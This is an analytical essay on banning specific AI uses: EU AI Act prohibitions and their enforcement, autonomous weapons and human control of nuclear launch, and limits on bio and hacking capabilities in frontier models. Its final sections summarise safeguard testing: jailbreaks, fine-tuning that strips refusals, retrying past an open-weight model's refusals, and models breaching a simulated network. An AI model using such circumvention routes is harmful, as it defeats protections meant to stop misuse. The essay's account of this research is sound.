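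Workers make up for some of this. If we assume that each of 200 staff in a call centre has a 1 per cent chance of complaining about the software, the chance of at least one complaint is about 87 per cent. The calculation fails if the software runs without their knowledge. Some workers may also fear being identified. The AI Office requires complainants to give their names, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Its whistleblower channel is anonymous, but it is meant for people with professional links to companies the Office oversees, and most employers fall under national authorities instead.

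Police forces are few and easy to find, and the requirement for a judge's approval is the closest equivalent in Article 5 to a clinic's licence. But a force that acted without approval would control the cameras, the watchlist and the records that would show the breach.

### Fines and the record so far

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is the same as for nudify tools and is the highest tier in the Act. A supermarket chain with sales of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million for tracking its cashiers' moods. Developers of general-purpose models who break the Act's rules for those models face at most €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover.

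Each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined, and fines for EU institutions are capped at €1.5 million. The largest fines may therefore never apply to welfare agencies and police forces, which are among the most likely offenders under two of the four bans. Unlike many cloning laws, the Act itself doesn't impose prison sentences.

The eight bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and national authorities could enforce them from 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models.

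Published accounts up to early December 2026 report no fine, formal investigation or withdrawn product under the eight original bans. The AI Office first used its investigatory powers on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers of advanced models about safety, and more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, but none of the questions concerned Article 5.

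National authorities had been able to enforce the bans for only 16 months, and they may have warned companies privately. Edwin Weijdema of Veeam, a data-protection software company, told Help Net Security that he expected more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. Such orders may get little publicity, so the lack of reported cases does not show whether companies are obeying the bans or authorities have not looked hard.

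### Where the demand is

The most extreme form of social scoring is a government system that rates citizens on everything from friendships to paying bills on time, and restricts travel, housing and jobs for those with low scores. No European government is known to have planned one, so the EU gave up almost nothing by banning it. This makes it the closest of these prohibitions to the ban on human cloning.

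European agencies did want narrower versions. The Commission's examples draw on a scandal in the Netherlands, where the tax authority profiled people who received childcare benefits, wrongly treated many as frauds and left families deep in debt. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that SyRI, another government fraud-detection system, was unlawful. Poland dropped a system that profiled unemployed people after a court found it unconstitutional. Courts acted in these cases before the AI Act existed, so the new ban may mostly reinforce limits that older laws already imposed.

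Police want live face recognition because a camera can watch a station entrance for a suspect far longer than an officer can. The EU gave this use the widest exceptions of the four. Police demand probably contributed to this, but so did stronger arguments, since finding a kidnapped child is easier to defend than measuring a cashier's mood. Gene editing similarly won supporters through its medical purpose.

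The EU also lets police buy the systems and run them on recorded footage. A force that already has cameras, software and a watchlist can break the ban just by switching the software to live use. Going from a lawfully cloned embryo to a cloned baby is much harder.

### Loopholes and vague words

Rights groups, including EDRi and Access Now, had campaigned for a much broader ban on biometric surveillance in public places than the Act contains. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of who uses it, so a private contractor working for an intelligence agency can benefit from the exclusion. Ireland and Denmark have treaty rights to opt out of some of the policing rules. Article 5 does not forbid identifying demonstrators from video the next day, although this may deter people from protesting nearly as much as identifying them on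 the spot.

The Commission suggests that the social scoring ban may apply to a system that tracks people in refugee camps to predict who will abscond. But it accepts using data on how well refugees behaved in a camp for decisions about resettlement or employment, because it considers the data relevant. It does not explain why obedience in a camp is relevant to whether someone should get a job.

The AI Act classifies many practices just outside the bans as "high-risk", including reading customers' emotions and identifying people from recorded video. These practices are supposed to face strict safeguards, but the EU has postponed the safeguards until 2 December 2027, William Fry reports. Until then, a company or police force that stays just outside a prohibition faces little regulation under the Act, although data protection law still applies.

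Businesses have different grounds for complaint, because they had to obey the rules for nearly six months with only draft guidelines. The Commission published the guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025) stated that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once translations were ready. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, dates the complete set of translations to 29 July 2025.

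The guidelines also leave much undecided. The Commission says that every case needs its own assessment and its examples are only indicative. It argues for reading the bans narrowly because the fines are so high, and for reading the medical and safety exception to the emotion ban narrowly because fundamental rights are at stake. A company whose software falls between the two cannot tell which principle will prevail. It might ask how important a score must be to count as "sufficiently important", or whether an employer who disciplines staff for smiling too rarely has inferred an emotion.

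Some of this vagueness comes from banning a purpose rather than a technology. A ban on all AI that analyses voices or faces would have been clearer, but it would also have outlawed passport gates and tools that help people with autism. Legislators who banned implanting cloned embryos did not face this choice, because no one had a harmless reason to implant one.

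## Autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear launch decisions

The AI Act does not apply to military AI, so limits have to come from treaties or each government's own rules. Governments have discussed banning weapons that choose and attack targets without human approval for more than a decade, but armies at war want these weapons, and agreement has been slow. A promise that humans will always decide whether to launch nuclear weapons is much closer to the cloning ban, because hardly any leader wants to give up that decision. But outsiders cannot check whether a government keeps this promise.

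### Degrees of autonomy

An attack involves finding an object, identifying it, choosing to attack it and guiding the weapon to it. The pilot of a simple radio-controlled drone does all of this, but designers can hand the steps to software one at a time. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that autonomous weapons are defined by what they do rather than what they look like. Once a person activates one, it can attack without further approval, and that person may not know which target it will hit, or when and where. Such weapons don't need AI. Since about 1980, navies have had radar-guided guns that can fire at incoming missiles without a sailor approving each shot, because the missiles arrive too quickly for that.

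AI makes it possible to do the same against vehicles and people on crowded ground, which are much harder to recognise than a missile over the sea. The war in Ukraine shows why armies want this. Jammers break the radio link between pilot and drone, often in the last stretch of the flight. *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), a report on the Hungarian news site Qubit, describes "last-mile" drones in that war that use AI for the final approach. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At those rates an army needs one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable also resist jamming, but the cable limits their range.

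A last-mile drone still attacks something that a person picked. To make it fully autonomous, a programmer has to add software that recognises targets and lets the drone attack them without human approval. The airframe, camera and explosive can stay the same. An army could install that software on thousands of drones before an offensive and remove it before any inspector arrived. A cloner can't remove the evidence this way, because it remains in the child's DNA.

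Battlefield reports seldom show how much a person decided. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) quotes a 2021 report to the UN Security Council on the war in Libya. The report described drones such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 hunting down retreating troops, and said they were programmed to attack without a data connection to their operator. The quoted passage does not make clear whether a person had chosen the targets first, and the paper says only that autonomous weapons "may" have seen their first combat there.

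Qubit reports that the Israeli army used AI to help compile lists of targets in Gaza. If an officer approves each strike, the weapon is not autonomous under any common definition. But an officer who approves a long list in a hurry may exercise very little judgement.

### Competing definitions

A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In a 2018 paper, China proposed a far narrower definition that covered only weapons that nobody could stop once started, that killed indiscriminately, and that could learn to do things their makers did not expect. Few generals would want such a weapon, so a ban using China's definition would require armies to give up almost nothing.

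Most of the diplomacy has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty for restricting weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It has 128 member states. A group of government experts has met under the treaty for years to draft possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

In 2025 the experts debated whether to add "identify" to the chair's draft, which covered systems that can "select and engage" a target. This was among the most debated issues of the week, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without human intervention. Adding the verb narrows the category, because a weapon is left out if a person has to do any of the three.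 A weapon still counts if a person set the parameters of the target beforehand.

On 5 September 2026 the members agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, the chair had told the experts the day before that a system counts because of what it "is capable of", regardless of its designers' intentions or its main function. The group had considered wording based on purpose but did not adopt it. A weapon counts if it chooses for itself among a class of targets, which the chair distinguished from an attack on a particular formation that soldiers had picked out.

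A test based on purpose would let a manufacturer avoid the restriction by advertising an autonomous drone as one that needs human approval. A test based on capability might cover almost any modern drone, since a software update could give it the forbidden ability. The EU's ban on nudify tools partly avoids this problem by making coverage depend on whether the user would need to make significant technical changes. The chair's explanation does not specify whether a drone is covered before anyone installs the update.

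### Banning some weapons and limiting the rest

Few governments or campaigners want to ban every autonomous weapon. Qubit reports that Cordula Droege, chief legal officer of the International Committee of the Red Cross, told the Guardian that a treaty should set red lines, above all against machines that target people. The coalition Stop Killer Robots also wants to outlaw weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. A group of states called this approach "two-tier" in a 2025 working paper for the CCW.

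The December draft follows that pattern. Its first tier prohibits using autonomous weapons that

- cause unnecessary suffering or are inherently indiscriminate;
- cannot be used in line with international humanitarian law, the body of law that protects civilians and limits how armies fight; or
- have effects that nobody can anticipate and limit as that law requires.

Under the second tier, which covers the remaining weapons, humans must exercise "context-appropriate" judgement and control. States "should" achieve this by limiting the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out alone. They should also ensure that the weapon can be switched off in time and cannot significantly change its own mission by learning during use.

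The first tier adds little to existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks on civilians. The ICRC's red line appears only in the second tier, where the draft recommends restricting these weapons to military objects. Because the draft uses "should", a state could ignore this recommendation and use autonomous drones to attack soldiers.

The draft also asks states not to make, buy, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. They may keep the minimum quantity needed for training and for developing countermeasures. That exception makes sense for mines or nerve gas, because a small stock has little military use. A minimum quantity restricts software very little, because an army can copy one retained program to every compatible drone it owns.

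The phrase "human judgement and control" is the hardest part of the text to enforce. At the September meeting, Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase should not require constant direct human control at every stage of a weapon's use, and that the text created no new legal obligations. By that reading, a commander who approves an area and a type of target in the morning has exercised control over everything the drones do there until the evening.

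### Votes in New York and consensus in Geneva

The UN General Assembly, where each state has one vote, has backed action on autonomous weapons by large margins. A United Nations record of 2023 shows that its disarmament committee approved the first resolution on the subject by 164 votes to 5, with India and Russia among the opponents. In December 2024 the full Assembly passed another by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records that the Assembly adopted a third in December 2025 by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. This time the United States and Israel joined Russia, Belarus, Burundi and North Korea in voting no, and China abstained. In October 2026, 163 states supported the committee's resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

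These resolutions are not binding, so states can vote for them without taking on any obligations. The CCW can produce binding protocols, but its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Before the CCW's review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

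The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a compromise that gives the experts two more years to develop an instrument. They will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" because it keeps the possibility of a treaty open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

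Both descriptions are fair. The experts now have their first instructions to write an instrument, but the states that produce the most autonomous weapons can still keep it voluntary. Some observers suggest negotiating outside the CCW. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did that in the 1990s, after the CCW's parties had agreed only to limited restrictions, and got a treaty in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China.

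### Would rivals comply?

Opponents of a ban can argue that a state that obeys it will lose to one that cheats. Drones that choose their own targets keep working when jammers cut the radio link, react faster than human pilots and need fewer operators. Outsiders can't tell by looking at a drone whether a human must approve its strikes. A government that complied would therefore give up an advantage in return for other states' promises, which it could not check. Some governments also say that new rules are unnecessary, because humanitarian law already applies to every weapon.

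Advocates of a ban reply that governments have outlawed weapons before, and that most armies obeyed even though some cheated. CCW members banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had used them widely, and such lasers have not become a normal weapon of war. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, created an inspectorate that oversaw the destruction of all stockpiles that members declared, completed in 2023. Syria used sarin on civilians before and after it joined, but few other governments took this as permission to rearm with gas.

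The bans on poison gas and blinding lasers are weaker precedents than they look, because armies had little use for either weapon. Gas is unreliable against troops with masks, and an army can kill or disable enemy soldiers without blinding them. The laser ban is also narrow. It covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies can still use lasers to measure distance and guide bombs.

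Landmines are a better comparison, since many armies found them useful. The treaty banning them still has wide support, and in December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 159 to 1 for a resolution promoting it. But in 2025 Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they would leave. They had kept the ban for years while invasion seemed unlikely, so their departure supports the claim that states give up a useful weapon only until they feel threatened.

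The two-tier proposal partly meets this objection because it would restrict much less than the landmine treaty does. A state could accept a ban on machines that target people and still keep autonomous defences against missiles, tanks and other drones, which probably provide most of the military advantage. The major powers may also want to keep the technology from others. According to Anews, the UN human rights office has warned that without a prohibition, armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly get weapons that target people. A treaty would not bind these groups, but it could discourage governments and manufacturers from supplying them.

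The argument about rivals also comes up in debates over advanced AI in general, but it is unusually strong for autonomous weapons because Russia and Ukraine are already fighting. A Ukrainian commander who is losing drones to jamming today has little reason to wait for a treaty that might arrive in 2028.

### Human control over nuclear launch

After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, both governments announced that the two leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was a sentence in a summary of the meeting, with no definitions or inspections.

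In 2022, the United States, Britain and France jointly pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. This pledge is broader than the Biden–Xi statement because it also covers the information a leader receives. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea joined neither statement.

American law restricts AI in nuclear launch decisions only weakly. The annual defence act that Congress passed in December 2024 states, as national policy, that AI should not compromise the principle that a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions" to carry it out, but it sets no penalty. A stronger 2023 bill from Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have denied federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but it did not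 pass in that Congress.

TRANSCEND Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) reports that Mexico and other states then took the matter to the General Assembly. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the nine opponents. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against it.

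The United States, Britain and France opposed a UN General Assembly resolution that sounds much like their own policy, probably in part because of its wording. The resolution covers whole command and communications systems as well as the launch decision. It also presents human control as a temporary measure until the world eliminates nuclear weapons, a goal these governments don't accept on the Assembly's preferred terms. Their vote suggests that they would resist a binding rule written by states without nuclear weapons, but it doesn't prove that they want machines to launch missiles.

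A 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement on nuclear arms, could have adopted common language. It ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

### Why few leaders want to delegate

A nuclear launch is a single act that only nine governments can carry out, and each closely guards the power to order one. Delegating that decision to an automated system would take away the leader's most important power and make the country's survival depend on software working correctly. If such a system had a one in a thousand chance of launching by mistake each year, the risk over 50 years would be about 5 per cent for one country. If all nine nuclear powers used such systems, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over the same period would be about 36 per cent. The one in a thousand figure is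 an assumption, but a government could hardly prove that the true figure was lower, because it cannot test the system in a real nuclear crisis.

If one state hands nuclear launch decisions to AI, its rivals gain nothing by doing the same. If Russia automated its launches, the United States would be in more danger, but copying Russia would not make it safer. As with cloning, a country loses nothing by holding back when its neighbour doesn't. The promise to keep humans in control of launches can therefore last even though no treaty requires it.

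A government might delegate launch decisions to an automated system mainly because it fears losing the ability to retaliate. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to allow retaliation if an American attack killed its leaders. According to most accounts, if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership failed, the system passed launch authority to a small crew in a bunker. Even the Soviet planners seem to have kept people at the last step, although accounts differ on how much the crew could decide.

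Submarines reduce this fear, because an enemy cannot easily find and destroy them all. Whittlestone and Clarke warn that AI could weaken this protection by helping an attacker find nuclear forces that used to be secure. A government that expected to lose its weapons within minutes would have a stronger motive to automate its response. Demand for delegating launch decisions to AI is low today, but the use of AI to locate weapons could increase it.

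### AI that shapes the advice

The promise covers who decides, but it covers much less of how that person comes to believe an attack is under way. AI can sort satellite and radar data, estimate how likely a warning is to be real, and draft the options that officers put in front of a president. General Anthony Cotton, then head of the US command responsible for nuclear weapons, said in 2024 that AI would help leaders make decisions but must never make them. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one fired from a nearby submarine takes less, so a president might have only minutes to study a recommendation before accepting it.

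In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more, and he correctly reported a false alarm. A modern system might be more accurate, but it might also present its conclusion with a confidence score and supporting evidence that a tired officer would find hard to doubt. Researchers call this tendency to trust a machine's output too readily automation bias, and the CCW draft calls for states to reduce it in autonomous weapons "as much as possible". A president who approves a recommendation without time to question it still meets the promise that a human will decide.

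Outsiders cannot verify how AI affects a state's nuclear decisions. Inspectors can count missiles in silos, but to verify this they would have to study the software, the data behind it, and how officers behave during exercises. No government would allow that, partly because an enemy who knew how its warning system worked could deceive it more easily. Even for conventional weapons, Türkiye insisted that the CCW text should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. An inspection would also cover only one version of the software, and a later update could change how it works.

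Governments can still take useful steps without inspections, such as telling each other what role they give to AI, warning each other about accidents and agreeing not to interfere with each other's warning systems. They have reason to be honest about the role of AI, because a rival that wrongly believes a country has automated its launches might strike first in a crisis. But a country trying to look tough might prefer to keep its rivals uncertain.

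### When the violator is a state

| Condition | Autonomous weapons | AI deciding a nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|
| Low demand | Absent, since armies already gain from them in war | Present, unless a government fears losing its ability to retaliate |
| Identifiable act | Weak, because the difference may lie in software and in what an operator did | Clear for the launch order, unclear for the advice behind it |
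| Enforcement points | Arms buyers, manufacturers and military lawyers | Launch crews and the officers who relay orders |
| Shared revulsion | Wide, but the main producers resist binding rules | Strong, even among most of those able to do it |
| Cost of one breach | Usually limited, but potentially very large for a swarm | Possibly a nuclear war |

A swarm is a large group of drones that coordinate their own attacks. Whittlestone and Clarke think there is a strong case for treating armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction, and that swarms would be easier to transport and hide than most other weapons of this kind. A treaty that allowed a few individual drones could therefore still need a strict limit on numbers, so the CCW draft's advice to limit the scale of operations may matter more than its general prohibitions.

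A clinic can stop a cloner because the government licenses the clinic and can punish the doctor. When the government is the violator, it controls the people who might object. For autonomous weapons, the closest substitute for the clinic's check comes when the military buys the weapon. At that stage, armed forces specify how operators will interact with the weapon and conduct legal reviews, according to a notice of a panel held during the talks, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. A ministry lawyer can refuse to approve a drone that nobody can switch off. But the lawyer works for the ministry, and the CCW draft only encourages states to share their review practices.

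Suppliers of chips, software and parts are more independent, especially if they are based abroad, and they can refuse to sell. Refusals might restrain a small state or an armed group, but would do little to restrain Russia, China or the United States, which can make most of what they need or buy it through other countries. Captured drones may show what their software could do, though a damaged drone might not show whether a person approved its last attack.

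In the nuclear case, the people who carry out a launch order are the nearest substitute. American land-based missiles need officers to turn keys. Replacing them with software would mean rebuilding a system that many engineers and commanders know well, and some of them would probably object or disclose the change. Launch officers can check that an order is authentic, but not whether the president gave it because of a false warning. The doctors who unknowingly implanted He Jiankui's edited embryos were in a similar position.

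## Biological weapons and hacking abilities in general-purpose models

The developer of a general-purpose model specifies what the model should do in much less detail than an army buying an autonomous weapon does, and has to test the model after training to find out what it has learned. That may include how to help someone grow a dangerous virus or break into a company's network. A capability ban would allow the model to be sold only if the developer removed such an ability or kept it from users.

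Cloning bans let fertility clinics keep all the skills a cloner would need and forbid only one use of them. Governments could treat AI the same way, since making biological weapons and breaking into computers are already crimes. The argument for also restricting models' abilities is that a capable model could enable many more people to commit these crimes, including some whom no prison sentence would deter. Punishing the attacker would also do little to help after a biological attack that killed thousands.

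### Knowledge with two uses

AI models now outperform people with PhDs at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions, writing laboratory instructions and working out why an experiment failed, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A team developing a vaccine needs all of this help. Someone trying to grow the same virus as a weapon would need it too, and would ask many of the same questions.

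Hacking is even harder to separate from legitimate work. To repair a flaw in a program, an engineer first has to find it, and often writes a short attack to prove that it is real. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites two accounts of an OpenAI security model's work on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. CyberScoop reported that the model had developed attacks for 948 flaws. TechCrunch reported that the same project had searched for flaws and prepared patches for 948 possible ones, at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each.

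AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows how general the skills behind hacking are. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models took control of its research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, typically needed about 15 hours and $168. Given only an objective, the models formed and tested hypotheses, built their own tools and drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Network engineers study the same subjects, and customers pay for a model that can work this way on their own software.

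The attack was easier in the test than it would be against a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, one important Windows protection was off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

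### Thresholds in company policies

A capability ban has to specify which abilities it forbids. An American bill on superintelligence lists several, but companies wrote most of the capability thresholds that have affected products so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each describe dangerous abilities in a safety policy and promise stronger safeguards once a model has them.

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all approached a capability threshold for biological weapons in 2025, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025). Google DeepMind said that a new version of its Gemini model might reach the threshold within months. Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI treated one of its products as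 highly capable in biology and chemistry.

None of these statements claimed that a novice had made anything dangerous with a model's help. A direct test would be a crime, so testers use harmless stand-ins and written questions. O'Brien and colleagues say that WMDP-Bio, a widely used multiple-choice test related to biological threats, measures factual knowledge but does not directly measure whether a model could help someone carry out an attack.

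The companies therefore act when they can no longer rule out a danger. This is sensible for a voluntary policy, because proof might come only with an attack, but it would be an awkward rule for a criminal court. Prosecutors in a cloning case have to prove that a doctor implanted a cloned embryo. A law that punished a company because officials could not rule out a danger would instead make the company prove that its model was safe.

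In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber ability, the highest in its policy. OpenAI had written the threshold, run the tests and chosen the consequences itself, and it could change the policy at any time.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer could keep a model from learning about a subject by removing documents about it before training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats.

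The filter flagged any document containing at least two technical terms from a list that another AI model had drawn from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strict version deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training. In the short final phase, a looser version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. This cut the share removed from that phase from about 9 to 5 per cent. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

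The team then used WMDP-Bio to measure what the models knew. A model can score 46 per cent on the original questions by always choosing the longest of the four answers, against 25 per cent for guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. It also made a harder version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

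That last result doesn't show the effect on the people most likely to notice a loss, because the team excluded virology and medical genomics from its general tests. Both subjects overlap with the material it was trying to remove. WMDP-Bio itself includes questions on viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into patients' cells in gene therapy. A model that knows nothing about them may be harmless, but it would be a poor assistant for a gene therapist.

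Filtering had its greatest advantage when someone tried to tamper with the model. A few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, had undone earlier safeguards in open-weight models. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. They also still lacked the filtered knowledge after further training on unrelated text, which quickly weakened the rival methods. Companies routinely adapt open models to their own work and might otherwise remove a safeguard by accident.

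The experiment did not reach the limit of the models' resistance. The team's attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, a serious effort for a hobbyist, but a government could easily do much more. The models were also tiny by commercial standards. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many. A model of that size might work out missing facts from the general science it has learned, but these experiments can't show whether it would.

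Filtering also leaves a model able to understand information it is given after training. The team wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models answered them well when given the summary of a scientific paper that contained each answer. A second method, applied after training, made models worse at using such documents, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document can read it without AI. This is true of a single fact, but a model might still help a novice to combine several documents or work out why an experiment failed.

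This weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train a model without the dangerous material, then let only approved scientists connect it to a database that contains the material. The team also tried teaching a model false facts about biological threats, but this worked no better than filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores.

Filtering training data would probably do much less against hacking than against biological weapons. A developer can filter out documents that contain the vocabulary of dangerous virology and lose only a small share of its data. The models that broke into Zero Energy relied on general programming skill, and few software companies would want a model without it.

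### Refusals and classifiers

Most commercial models learn the dangerous material, and their developers then train them to refuse certain requests. Developers also add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. They blocked clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of attacks, and ambiguous ones, such as searching software for flaws. They also blocked many requests that were probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much wider than for any earlier model.

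The margin annoys customers because attackers are rare. Suppose a model receives a million security questions a day, and one in a thousand comes from an attacker. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of attackers' questions and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the rest would block 990 questions from attackers and 49,950 from honest users. About 98 per cent of the blocked questions would come from honest users, and ten from attackers would still get through. These rates are invented, but the imbalance appears whenever honest users greatly outnumber attackers.

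Users sometimes get around these safeguards with techniques known as jailbreaks. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release and found no jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company added that perfect resistance is probably impossible at present and that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak. It therefore also watches for misuse and keeps customers' data for 30 days so it can investigate.

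As with image generators, none of this binds people who run an open-weight model themselves, and they can usually undo the training that makes it refuse. Hackers do not need to do this with current open-weight models. When AISI tested one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, it occasionally refused, but AISI got past the refusals by trying again. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in a joint British and American test.

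### Choosing who gets the ability

Companies can also keep an ability in the model and restrict who may use it. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI simulation of a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Anthropic kept the model off general sale and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. On 2 June it announced that it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to a copy of its home page in Robelk's *Fable 5 is nothing besides expensive loops*.

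A week later Anthropic released the next model in two versions with essentially the same weights. Fable 5, for the public, had the strong classifiers, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. The ban therefore limited customers' access without changing the model's capabilities.

OpenAI has adopted a similar system. GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking tasks for ordinary users, while approved customers get more access through a programme called Daybreak. Its Red tier offers advanced or unreleased models to companies that test systems by attacking them, and its Blue tier is for defenders. In November OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber, which it says beats Astra at most security tasks, to a limited number of Red customers first. Users must pass extra identity and account checks, and the model reports back to OpenAI more often when a request is risky.

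Some security researchers complain that the limits on the Blue tier handicap them against criminals who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Any restriction that stops an attacker may also slow someone who would have fixed the flaw first. Cloning bans don't have this problem, because a doctor who wants to prevent cloning loses nothing under a ban.

A company that releases its model weights publicly can still delay the release, which gives defenders a little warning. The Chinese company Z.ai said in August that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

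### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department used its export powers to order Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular advanced model.

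Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government has not published the order. The public therefore knows the government's reasoning mainly from Anthropic, the company it restricted. Anthropic says that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

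The government appears to have asked whether someone could get past the safeguards, while Anthropic thought it should ask whether doing so gave an attacker anything that other models did not. Anthropic's test is better suited to a capability ban because it considers the harm a restriction could prevent. The company also argued that the government's test would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. But Anthropic had a product to defend, and officials may have had evidence they did not share.

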